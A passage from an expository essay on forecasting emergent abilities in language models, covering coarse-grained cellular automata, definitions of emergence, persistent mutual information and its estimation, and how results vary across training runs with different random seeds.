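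Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), call a detail relevant if changing it alters the system's later course, and irrelevant if it makes no difference to long-term behaviour. Under rule 146, for example, they could eliminate 652 of the 2,048 possible blocks of eleven cells without losing anything that mattered later. Changing relevant details, such as a few cells under rule 146, can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider region but leave the solid blocks exactly the same. They also give the example of a chaotic system that can settle into either of two regions of behaviour. A coarse description can record which region the system is in, but not its path within it.

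A description can still be useful after losing relevant detail. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it gives a three-colour automaton that still shows empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, but no longer shows exactly where each car is.

The evidence is weaker for systems that are known to be irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to have been proved irreducible. They reduced it to a predictable rule, but only by tracking the block 01010, which rule 110 never produces. Any copies in the starting row vanish after one step, so the coarse rule predicts that there will be no more of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld conceded that this result might seem trivial, and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical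 analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) overstates it by presenting rule 110 as a complex system that becomes much simpler at the right level of description. Israeli and Goldenfeld's better example is a 14-state automaton, designed by Albert and Culik, that can imitate any other automaton. Its coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest. Even here, they had to choose how to fill in entries that the original design had left blank.

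They also tried to explain why they found coarse descriptions so often. With blocks of two cells, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to a two-colour rule. For random four-colour automata, the success rate was about one in 16 million. They suggest that the rates differ because a rule for large blocks has an enormous table of cases but contains no more information than the small rule that generated it, so the table is full of regularities. They argue from numerical experiments that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. They have not proved this, and many of the coarse descriptions could be as trivial as rule 110's.

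Even if someone would have to simulate a system to know every detail, it does not follow that nobody can predict its coarse features without simulating it. Havlík's argument about training relies on the same faulty inference.

Not every coarse feature is predictable, though. For rule 128, some projections work and others fail. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions are available, and that we only choose among them according to our interests. They could search for projections exhaustively because they knew the complete rule and it was tiny. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so researchers have to guess at a coarse quantity, measure it on models they have trained, and see whether it follows an approximate rule.

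### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues require an emergent system to have a shorter description that still predicts its behaviour, and they cite Israeli and Goldenfeld in support. On this view, emergence makes prediction easier. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, if imperfectly, from interest rates and unemployment without following every person. By contrast, Broad tied emergence to a failure of prediction, as did Wei and colleagues.

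Krakauer and colleagues therefore object to work on language models that treats emergence as a sudden or surprising gain in accuracy. They argue that neither suddenness nor surprise shows that anything inside the model has reorganised. For example, a program might fail until its last control loop is in place and then work perfectly, a jump in performance that would not count as emergence in their sense.

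They also think claims about a trained system need more evidence than claims about a physical one. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its atoms interact, without any training. A language model absorbs huge amounts of structured information from human text, and training adjusts every parameter separately, so training could have built the behaviour behind its good answers piece by piece. To rule this out, researchers have to look inside the network for a compact representation that the model uses.

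One possible case of emergence without any increase in scale is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. But another group described the same internals as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model relies on the representation.

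Krakauer and colleagues' account is better suited to explaining existing models than to forecasting future ones. A short description can work well once a system has organised itself in a certain way, yet not help predict when that will happen. For example, the equations for a liquid's flow do not give its boiling point. Krakauer and colleagues accept a break in scaling, where the trend from smaller systems stops holding for larger ones, as one sign of emergence. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when extrapolating from smaller models fails to predict it, which is what happens at such a break, so the two usages conflict less than the complaint suggests.

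The looser usage also has practical advantages. Anyone with the test scores of a series of models can apply Wei and colleagues' definition, even to models whose weights a company keeps secret. Researchers could apply the stricter test to very few abilities today, because hardly anyone knows what the relevant mechanisms look like. Developers also need a word for abilities that their small models gave no sign of, whatever the mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues admit that even complexity science has no single accepted definition of emergence. The looser usage does harm when readers take "emergent" to mean that the model has undergone something like a phase transition, which a graph of scores cannot establish.

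### Loss, averages and single abilities

A forecaster needs a coarse description of a model, and that description must follow a rule of its own as models grow. Three obvious candidates are the model's loss, its average score over many tests, and its score on a single ability.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's check has a rough counterpart for loss. Suppose a developer trains several models from the same recipe with different random seeds. If loss follows its own rule, the differences between the models' weights should hardly matter, and size, data and compute should be enough to predict the loss. The good record of scaling laws suggests that this is roughly true. But loss, though easy to measure, does not necessarily measure what people want to know. Three-digit sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could go from always failing at them to always getting them right while its loss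 barely moved. Hayek warned economists about a similar problem in his 1974 Nobel lecture. He thought that the theory of unemployment with the strongest quantitative support was fundamentally false, and that only some aspects of events in complex fields can be measured.

An average over many tests may be easier to predict than a single test, because a model that does better than the trend on some tests and worse on others has deviations that partly cancel. However, a forecaster who predicts the average correctly can still miss the ability that matters. If one test in a hundred goes from 0% to 80% and the other scores stay the same, the average rises by only 0.8 points. The average also depends on the choice of tests.

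People usually most want to forecast a single ability, but that is the least certain to follow a rule of its own. Suppose two models each get 1% of three-digit sums right. One has nearly learned to carry digits but keeps making a small mistake at the end, while the other is guessing. A somewhat larger version of the first might do far better than a larger version of the second. The score would then fail for the same reason "at least one black cell" failed for rule 128, because it would treat two cases as the same even though they develop differently. A finer measure that distinguished the two models might predict how larger versions would perform.

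Whether such a measure exists for a given ability is an open question. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody yet has a theory of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require a change in its internal structure. In the terms of *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, this is a theory problem, so more scores on the same tests will not be enough to solve it.

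## Persistent mutual information: how much of its past a system carries forward

A forecaster with no theory of a system may still have a record of its past behaviour. Information theory can measure how much that record could reveal about the future, however the forecaster analyses it. In *Quantifying Emergence in Terms of Persistent Mutual Information*, Ball, Diakonova and MacKay (2010) applied this idea to the distant future and used it to define precisely the distinction between anticipating and predicting.

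### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome before seeing it. If an outcome X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where Σ means adding up over all possible values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, and log₂ ½ is −1, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits, and eight give 3.

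Mutual information measures how much one outcome reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and calls the result to a clerk, who writes it down. The toss has 1 bit of entropy and so does the note. If the clerk never makes a mistake, the pair has only two possible outcomes, heads-heads and tails-tails, so its entropy is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the clerk ignores the referee and writes down the result of another coin toss, the pair has four equally likely outcomes and 2 bits of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If the clerk mishears one call in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

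*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield, 2008) describes mutual information as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other. This reduction is the same whichever of the two variables is known. Mutual information also captures relationships that a correlation coefficient can miss, such as a curve that falls and then rises, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

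### Ball and colleagues' two kinds of emergence

Ball and colleagues start from an ensemble, meaning all the ways a system of a certain kind could have turned out, each with its probability. A realisation is one run drawn from the ensemble. They call behaviour weakly emergent if an observer can anticipate it from other realisations, and strongly emergent if an observer can forecast it only from that realisation's own past.

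Nearly every child learns to speak, so someone who has watched other children can anticipate that a new child will too. But the best evidence of which language a child will speak at thirty is the language the child speaks now. In Ball and colleagues' terms, learning to speak is weakly emergent, while which language the child speaks is strongly emergent. This classification depends on the ensemble. If it contains only children from a village where everyone speaks Welsh, watching other children is enough to anticipate the language too.

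Ball and colleagues use a magnet as their physical example. When a piece of hot iron cools below a critical temperature, the magnetic moments of its atoms line up. Anyone who has seen this happen in other pieces can anticipate that the next one will become magnetised. But if nothing favours one direction, only that piece's own history shows which way its magnetisation points.

Ball and colleagues do not use "weakly emergent" and "strongly emergent" as Bedau or other philosophers do. They call the direction of magnetisation strongly emergent, but they do not claim that physics cannot explain it. Gmeiner (2012), in *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence*, considers it an open question whether anything in the real world is strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense, and he classes the magnetisation of iron as weakly emergent.

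### Leaving out the present

Persistent mutual information (PMI) is the mutual information between a system's past and its future after a gap of length τ (the Greek letter tau):

I(τ) = H(past) + H(future from τ on) − H(past and that future together)

The past is the system's whole history up to time 0, and the future is everything from time τ onwards; the interval between them belongs to neither. No forecasting method that uses only the system's past can provide more information about this future than the PMI, I(τ).

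The gap excludes short-lived memory. Imagine a faulty lamp that has a 10% chance of switching between on and off each second. Its state now is a good guide to its state a second later, and the mutual information between its past and a future that starts one second later is 0.53 bits, the same as for the careless clerk. If the future starts ten seconds later instead, the mutual information is about 0.008 bits, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the gap grows, because the lamp's past has no permanent effect on its state. Without a gap, the measure would be positive for the lamp and for most other systems in which one moment resembles the next.

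Ball and colleagues add that the gap makes PMI robust to noise, chaotic detail and coarse data. The observer chooses the length of the gap and has to learn from the system how long its short-term correlations last.

### An infinite gap

As τ grows without limit, only permanent memory is left. Ball and colleagues derive a simple formula for it. Suppose that each realisation settles permanently into one of several regimes, entering regime i with probability p_i, and that within a regime the system eventually forgets everything else about its past. A long enough stretch of past or future identifies the regime.

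Mutual information can also be written as the average of log₂ of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that a past *a* and a future *b* occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent.

1. The probability of a and b together, both in regime i, is p_i × P_i(a) × P_i(b), where P_i is the probability within that regime. The regime has to occur only once.
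2. The separate probabilities are p_i × P_i(a) for the past and p_i × P_i(b) for the future. Multiplying them gives p_i² × P_i(a) × P_i(b).
3. The ratio is 1/p_i, since everything else cancels.
4. Averaging log₂(1/p_i) over the regimes gives

I(∞) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The infinite-time PMI here is the entropy of the choice of regime. A magnet that is equally likely to settle up or down has an infinite-time PMI of 1 bit. If a stray field makes 90% of the magnets point up, the value falls to 0.47 bits. If the field makes them all point up, it is zero, although every magnet still holds its direction perfectly. PMI measures only what a system's past adds to an observer's knowledge of the ensemble, and it adds nothing when all the magnets are known to point up.

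This means nobody can measure the PMI of magnets by watching a single one for a long time, because its record would show only "up", with no sign that "down" had been possible. Ball and colleagues therefore require several independent realisations. The result also depends on how those realisations began. In a deterministic system, each p_i is the share of starting states that lead to regime i. In a system with random disturbances, early fluctuations may largely determine the p_i.

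How much the observer knows about the direction also depends on when the record ends. A record that ends after the iron has cooled gives the full bit, but one that ends while the iron is still hot gives practically no information, because the atoms have not yet lined up. A high PMI therefore does not mean that anyone could have predicted the outcome before the system began to settle on it.

### Cycles and chaos in the logistic map

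Ball and colleagues tested PMI on the logistic map, a formula that produces each number in a series from the one before:

x_(n+1) = λ × x_n × (1 − x_n)

The numbers stay between 0 and 1. The constant λ, which can be anything up to 4, determines whether they settle into a cycle or vary chaotically.

At λ = 3.5 the values settle into a cycle of four: 0.501, 0.875, 0.383, 0.827, and then 0.501 again. Someone who starts watching at a random moment has a one in four chance of finding the series at each point of the cycle, so the infinite-time PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A single observation predicts the value 100,000 steps later, which will be the same because 100,000 is a multiple of four. Ball and colleagues call this case anomalous because the "choice" is only when the observer starts. Conveniently, though, they can sample all four possibilities from one long run by shifting the starting time,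 which would not work for a magnet.

At λ = 4 the series is fully chaotic. A small error in x doubles with each step on average, so the infinite-time PMI is zero, but only if x is measured with limited precision. If x were known exactly, the formula would determine every later value and no information would be lost. The calculation therefore has to fix the precision first and then lengthen the gap.

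Between these extremes, the map can be chaotic and periodic at once. At λ = 3.6 the values fall into two bands, one from about 0.32 to 0.60 and the other from about 0.79 to 0.90, and the series alternates between them. Where it lands within a band is chaotic. An observer who knows the current band can predict the band a million steps later, though not the value. This predictability contributes log₂ 2 = 1 bit to the PMI. In general, the infinite-time PMI is at least the logarithm of the number of bands, and it is higher if the bands contain a finer cycle. Like Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions, the bands follow a simple rule even though the detail inside them does not.

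To check this numerically, Ball and colleagues let the map settle for at least 100,000 steps and then compared 5,000 pairs of values 100,000 steps apart. As they raised λ, the measured PMI rose by one bit each time the period doubled. In a more detailed run over part of the chaotic range, with a gap of a million steps, PMI fell as 16 bands merged into eight, then four, then two. For many values of λ, the measured PMI was higher than the logarithm of the number of main bands. Ball and colleagues attribute this to finer cycles, but they also mention correlations that fade so slowly that they outlast the gap. Measurements with a finite gap cannot distinguish these correlations from permanent ones.

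### Excess entropy

When the gap is zero, PMI equals excess entropy, an older measure defined as the mutual information between a system's entire past and its entire future. Feldman and colleagues also describe it as the information an observer must gather to see how random a process really is. For example, if a series strictly alternates between 0 and 1, an observer who hasn't seen any of it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the first symbol. After seeing that symbol, the observer has no uncertainty about the rest. The observer overestimated the randomness by 1 bit in total, so the excess entropy is 1 bit.

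For a pure cycle, excess entropy and infinite-time PMI are equal, because the past is as informative about the distant future as it is about the next step. For the faulty lamp, the excess entropy is 0.53 bits and the infinite-time PMI is zero. In the banded part of the logistic map, PMI reflects the number of bands, while excess entropy also reflects short-term correlations inside them.

Whether excess entropy is also positive in full chaos, as Ball and colleagues say, depends on how the observer records the series. At λ = 4, if the observer notes only whether each value is above or below one half, the record is statistically the same as a series of fair coin tosses and has zero excess entropy. If the observer records values to two decimal places, each one gives a good idea of the next, so the excess entropy is positive.

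The better measure depends on the forecast. The 0.53 bits that infinite-time PMI leaves out are useful for predicting whether the lamp will be on in the next second. Gmeiner proves that PMI never exceeds excess entropy for stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. Excess entropy, in turn, never exceeds a third measure, statistical complexity. To calculate statistical complexity, an analyst groups all pasts that lead to the same forecast and takes the entropy of the groups. It represents the memory that an ideal forecaster would need.

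Gmeiner also works out some cases exactly, including the one-dimensional Ising model, a long row of atoms in which each tends to point the same way as its neighbours. Position along the row takes the place of time. Excess entropy is positive because nearby atoms tend to agree. PMI is zero because the agreement fades with distance, and the row never becomes magnetised as a whole. He takes this as a sign that PMI is better than excess entropy for identifying emergent structure, though he thinks there are too few worked examples to be sure.

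Another case is the Thue-Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. This gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001, and so on. The rule involves no randomness, but the infinite-time PMI is infinite, because a long stretch of the sequence shows where the blocks of two, four, eight and every higher power of two symbols begin. Each block size adds another bit of information that holds for the whole sequence. A large PMI is therefore not evidence that the underlying rule is complicated.

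Two of Gmeiner's general claims are too broad. He says that PMI is zero for every Markov process (one whose next value depends only on a fixed number of recent ones), but this holds only for processes whose starting state eventually stops affecting them. The strictly alternating series is a Markov process, and its PMI is 1 bit by his own result for cycles. He also says that PMI equals excess entropy only when a process has no lasting randomness, but both are zero for repeated coin tosses, another of his examples.

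### Estimating PMI from samples

In practice, researchers don't know the probabilities in the formula and have to estimate them from samples. The obvious method is to divide the possible values into intervals and count how many samples fall into each combination of past and future intervals. With 100 intervals for each, there are 10,000 combinations, so 5,000 samples would leave at least half of them empty.

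Ball and colleagues instead used a method from *Estimating Mutual Information* by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. In the simplest case, the past and future are each a single number, so every sample is a point on a graph with the past on one axis and the future on the other.

1. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 4.
2. Count the points whose past lies within that distance, whatever their future. Call this number n₁.
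3. Count the points whose future lies within that distance, whatever their past. Call this n₂.
4. With N points in all, the estimate is roughly the average of log₂(k × N / (n₁ × n₂)). Kraskov and colleagues' exact formula includes a correction for small counts.

If past and future are independent, the share of points close in both is the product of the shares close in each, so n₁ × n₂ is about k × N and the estimate is zero. Suppose instead that the points come from magnets, with some variation in strength that doesn't affect the estimate. Half the points cluster at up-up and half at down-down. Because each cluster has only N/2 points, n₁ × n₂ is about k × N/2. The ratio of k × N to n₁ × n₂ is then about 2, and the estimate is about 1 bit.

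The estimate also cannot go much above log₂(N/k), however strong the relationship between past and future is, because the k nearest neighbours are close in both, so neither n₁ nor n₂ can fall much below k. With 5,000 samples and k = 4, the limit is about 10.3 bits, and the method cannot distinguish between cycles with periods much longer than 1,250.

Ball and colleagues checked this at the value of λ where the period of the logistic map has doubled infinitely many times and the true PMI is infinite. They used between 1,000 and 41,000 samples (N) and values of k from 1 to 50. The measured PMI rose with the logarithm of N/k at a slope of about 0.9, close to the expected 1. At this λ, the measured value depended far more on the number of samples than on the map.

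The limit makes strong relationships harder to measure than weak ones. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) prove in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* that, for two variables, nearest-neighbour methods of this kind need roughly twice as many samples for each additional bit of mutual information. If Y is X plus noise a thousandth as wide as the range of X, the mutual information is about 10 bits and the method needs at least around 1,000 samples. If the noise is a millionth as wide as the range of X, it needs at least about a million. In their simulations, the methods needed even more samples than this.

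A better method cannot remove the problem entirely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method gives a lower bound on mutual information that is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution, it will almost never report more than 2 ln N + 5 in natural units, or about 32 bits for 5,000 samples. To see why, suppose that no value occurs twice in the 5,000 samples. The source might have infinitely many possible values, but a source with only a hundred million equally likely values would also produce no repeats about 88% of the time. The method has to allow for that second source, whose entropy is less than 27 bits, and mutual information can't be higher than the entropy of either variable.

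Methods that make assumptions can give higher estimates. Gao and colleagues' correction assumes the points lie close to a straight line within each small neighbourhood, and it did much better on smooth relationships with little noise. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the entropies separately and subtracting them, which worked well in their tests but has no guarantee. If an assumption is wrong, the estimate may be wrong, and the samples may not reveal the error. When realisations are expensive, as with training runs of large models, even the simple limit is severe, because ten realisations with k = 1 can show at most about 3.3 bits.

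### When PMI grows with precision

Magnets and short cycles have only a few possible outcomes, but some systems retain a quantity that can take any value in a range. Ball and colleagues' example is the standard map, a model of a rotor kicked at regular intervals. Its state is an angle x and a momentum p. At each step p changes by K × sin x, where K is the strength of the kick, and then x changes by the new p. Both values wrap around after a full circle.

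Ball and colleagues started 3,000 copies at random, ran each for 3,000 steps and compared the first and last states. For kicks of strength up to about 6, the measured PMI kept rising linearly with the logarithm of N/k rather than approaching a fixed value, as if the true value were infinite. They therefore reported the slope of the line instead of a number of bits.

For very weak kicks, the slope can be derived theoretically. The first and last states consist of two numbers each, but weak kicks conserve the rotor's energy, so only three of the four numbers can vary independently. The pairs of states therefore fill a three-dimensional space, and the slope is (2 + 2 − 3) / 3 = 1/3, which means it takes eight times as many samples to gain one more bit. The measurements agreed with this. Each further binary digit of the conserved energy adds another bit to the PMI.

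The slope was highest near K = 1, around the strength at which momentum begins to drift without limit. Changes there are unusually slow, so Ball and colleagues warn that 3,000 steps may not have been enough to show the permanent value. At K = 7 and above, PMI was indistinguishable from zero. For systems like this, a PMI figure means little unless it is reported with the precision of the measurement.

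### Is it a measure of emergence?

Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015), in *The Elusive Present*, argue that infinite-time PMI detects only cyclic structure and so is not a general measure of emergent organisation. They split PMI into two parts. One is information about the distant future that the past shares with the values observed during the gap. The other, elusive information, is absent from those values. They show that the elusive part tends to zero as the gap grows for a broad class of processes, and conjecture that it does so more generally. In their examples, the remaining part is positive only if the process has a cycle, possibly with noise on top. A noisy process with a period of three gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, however much other structure it has. They also repeated the logistic map calculation with a different method and got the same results as Ball and colleagues, and they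 interpret these values as a count of cycles and bands.

This seems right for the processes they study. But they assume that a process is ergodic, meaning that one sufficiently long run shows everything the process can do, in the right proportions. Magnets are not ergodic, because a magnet that has settled into "up" will never show "down". The criticism therefore applies to someone with a single long record, but not to someone who compares many separate realisations. Permanent choices, such as a magnet's direction, appear only in that comparison. However, Ball and colleagues calculated PMI only for deterministic maps. They mention magnets as an example without measuring any, and they describe random systems and real-world data as remaining challenges.

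### What PMI leaves out

PMI measures how much information the past holds but provides no method for using it. Ara and colleagues point out that a list of recent values may not be enough, however long it is. One of their examples is the Even Process, a series of 0s and 1s that is random except that the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. If the last hundred values are all 1s, those values alone don't show whether the next one must be a 1. A forecaster can tell by keeping track of whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. Knowing what to track requires a model of the process, which PMI does not provide.

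PMI also doesn't account for how much computing a prediction takes. Suppose each realisation is a computer that runs a cryptographic random number generator from its own secret 128-bit key. A long stretch of output is in principle enough to identify the key, and the key determines all later output, so the PMI is about 128 bits. But such generators are designed so that no feasible amount of computing can recover the key, so to a real forecaster the output looks like coin tosses. An estimate of the PMI from any realistic number of samples would also be near zero.

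PMI also does not depend on whether the outcome matters to anyone. A magnet that settles up or down has a PMI of 1 bit, even though the two directions are equally good for many purposes. If one realisation in a hundred settles into a disastrous regime and the rest settle into a harmless one, the infinite-time PMI is only 0.08 bits.

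## What repeated training runs show about chance and history

Repeating a training recipe with different random seeds shows which features of the resulting models are the same in every run and which differ. A forecaster can anticipate the shared features from the recipe, but has to look for signs of the others in the history of the particular run. Researchers have made this comparison for a few kinds of model, nearly all of them small.

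### A change in one starting weight

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small network to sort tiny images into ten categories. They then trained a second copy with the same random choices, but changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three passes through the training images, one copy was 41% accurate and the other 31%. After all 500 passes, they classified 90.0% and 90.1% of the test images correctly.

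They repeated this 100 times, nudging a different weight each time. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when they varied every source of randomness at once. Yet two runs with different nudges typically gave different answers for 10.6% of the test pictures. A small language model's overall quality also barely changed from run to run, but pairs of runs disagreed about the most likely next word 17.7% of the time.

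Havlík compares this sensitivity to the butterfly effect in weather models. The comparison fits the individual answers better than the overall accuracy, which someone who had seen a few of the runs could have predicted to within about half a point. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that the distance between the weights of two nearly identical image models did not grow exponentially during training, although simple models of chaos suggest it would.

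### What the runs of a recipe have in common

Loss is about the easiest property of a model to predict from other runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on five runs of a language model with 300 million parameters, which differed in both their starting weights and the order of their data. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008, or a difference of less than 1% in the typical probability of the correct token. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave almost the same spread.

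Test scores averaged over several benchmarks are fairly steady too. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 50 language-model runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy. They also learned on a similar schedule, and at every size they began to give non-random answers around step 1,000 of 143,000. Someone who had watched a few of these runs could have predicted when the next one would reach that point.

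The individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%.

Results on a single benchmark can also vary more between seeds than averages do. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a preliminary stage of training on artificial data improves a language model. With three seeds, the average score without that stage was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the stage added 1.7 to 1.9 points. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one seed could have concluded either that it helped with grammar or that it did harm.

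*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than van der Wal and colleagues. It reports that benchmark accuracies varied greatly across eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting weights differed, although one benchmark and the loss were relatively stable. Different purposes may explain part of the disagreement. A variation of one or two points matters a good deal when comparing two architectures, but very little when judging whether a model can answer science questions at all.

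The loss can hide differences in what models predict. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models gave to each possible next token. Models with different seeds first became more alike, as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart, as they started to use the context. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at predicting text even while they grew apart.

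By the end of training, the runs agreed closely on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. This makes it easier to use other runs to predict how a model will handle ordinary grammar than to predict the probabilities it will give rare words. However, models can give a rare word different probabilities and still have the same abilities.

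### Abilities that only some runs gain

If training runs with the same recipe all score close to one typical value, a forecaster who has seen several can roughly predict the next. Prediction is harder when some runs gain an ability and others with the same recipe do not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern on four tasks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

- **Addition.** Small models practised sums with numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using markers to keep track of the digits. The test used 40 digits. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each size, varying either the number of layers (from 1 to 12) or the width of the layers.
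- **Counting.** The models practised writing out sequences of up to 30 consecutive numbers and had to continue the pattern to a length of 60. There were 250 seeds at each size.
- **Forming questions.** Models with three to six layers learned to turn statements into questions. The practice examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second works for "The cat that can swim will sleep", which should become "Will the cat that can swim sleep?" There were 80 seeds for each set-up.
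- **MMLU.** Zhao and colleagues took two existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and exam questions, with 80 random restarts in the main experiments.

On all four tasks, some combinations of model and data produced two separate groups of runs. On addition, one group handled the longer sums well and the other badly. On the question task, most runs with six-layer models scored 100% on the sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0% because they had learned to move the first verb. When exam questions made up 5% of the smaller Qwen model's training mixture, most runs scored near 0% on MMLU. At 10% there were two groups, and above 20% every run scored around 25% or better.

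Strict marking does not fully explain the two groups. For the sums, Zhao and colleagues also took the highest loss on any single token of each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure has no pass mark, but the runs still fell into two groups at the sizes where the split in accuracy was clearest. They also found more than one group in the loss on MMLU and on the question task. The distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 seeds, however, had a single peak.

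Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models clustered around 70% on the question task and evidently applied neither rule consistently. This does not fit the researchers' claim that each model firmly knows or does not know a given concept. The larger models did better on average but split into two groups, so the result of a single run was harder to anticipate at larger scale.

The MMLU experiment is weaker evidence than the others about training a language model from scratch. All its runs started from the same trained model, with only the top part randomised. A score of 25% is no better than random guessing. The main difference between the groups was that one had learned to give valid answers to multiple-choice questions, although some runs in that group had also recovered a little of the original model's knowledge.

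### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Suppose that failed runs of a recipe score 5% and successful ones score 90%. A developer trains models of four sizes many times each, and the share of successful runs rises from 20% at the smallest size to 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score would rise steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but the most common score would jump from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third.

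A developer who trains just one model of each size never sees the shares. There is a 54% chance that the scores start at 5%, jump once to 90% and stay there. The jump would look like a threshold, but the model size at which it appears depends on luck. There is also a 39% chance that the score falls at least once as the models grow.

Zhao and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the addition task. Counting a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the long sums right, they saw the share of successes and the average score of the successful runs change gradually at the point where the most common score shot up. By picking out particular seeds, they could also draw scaling curves for the counting task that rose almost in a straight line or leapt upwards. (Using the same seed at two sizes does not make the models related, because a larger network needs a different set of starting weights.)

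There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size. No run could handle the longer sums at the smallest sizes, but successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a developer training one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

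The share of runs that succeed does not always rise with model size. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider while keeping four layers, the average score fell over part of the range before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving as width increased.

These findings don't establish that the jumps in large language models are usually of this kind, because Zhao and colleagues mostly studied tiny models on tasks that require going beyond the training examples, where several solutions can fit the same data. OpenAI reported results for only one GPT-3 model of each size, so we can't tell from those results whether another 13-billion-parameter run would also have got 8% of three-digit sums right.

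### How many bits a run's history could supply

Ball and colleagues' formula for permanent choices sets a limit on how much a run's history could help. The application to training runs here is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Suppose a share q of the runs of a recipe gain an ability and keep it for good, and the rest never gain it. The entropy of this outcome is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

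The mutual information between a run's history and whether the run ends up with the ability cannot exceed the entropy of that outcome.

| Share of runs that gain the ability | Correct guesses without any history | Most that history can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 30% | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits |

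The middle column is for a forecaster who knows q and always predicts the more common outcome. When almost no runs gain the ability, or almost all do, this forecaster is nearly always right and has little to learn from the particular run. If q rises steadily with model size, the most that a run's history can add to the forecast grows until half the runs succeed, then shrinks.

The figure of 0.08 bits is an average over all runs, and it can understate the value of watching a run. If one run in a hundred gains an ability, a sign that identifies that run with certainty supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the ability is dangerous, a developer would most want to know about that run. The limit also applies to only one yes-or-no outcome. Runs can differ permanently in many other ways, so the PMI of the whole training process could be much higher.

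Estimating q takes more runs than most researchers can afford. In the PolyPythias collection, two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs went wrong, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusually low final scores. Taking q as 20% gives a limit of 0.72 bits. But two failures in ten are compatible with a true q from about 3% to 56%, which puts the limit between about 0.2 bits and 1 bit.

### When a run's course becomes fixed

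The limit is reached only if the history already reveals the outcome. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict the final scores of the PolyPythias runs from statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread. They fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) into five states. Most runs went through the states in order. The two bad runs left the usual path long before their scores dropped, and later fell back into earlier states.

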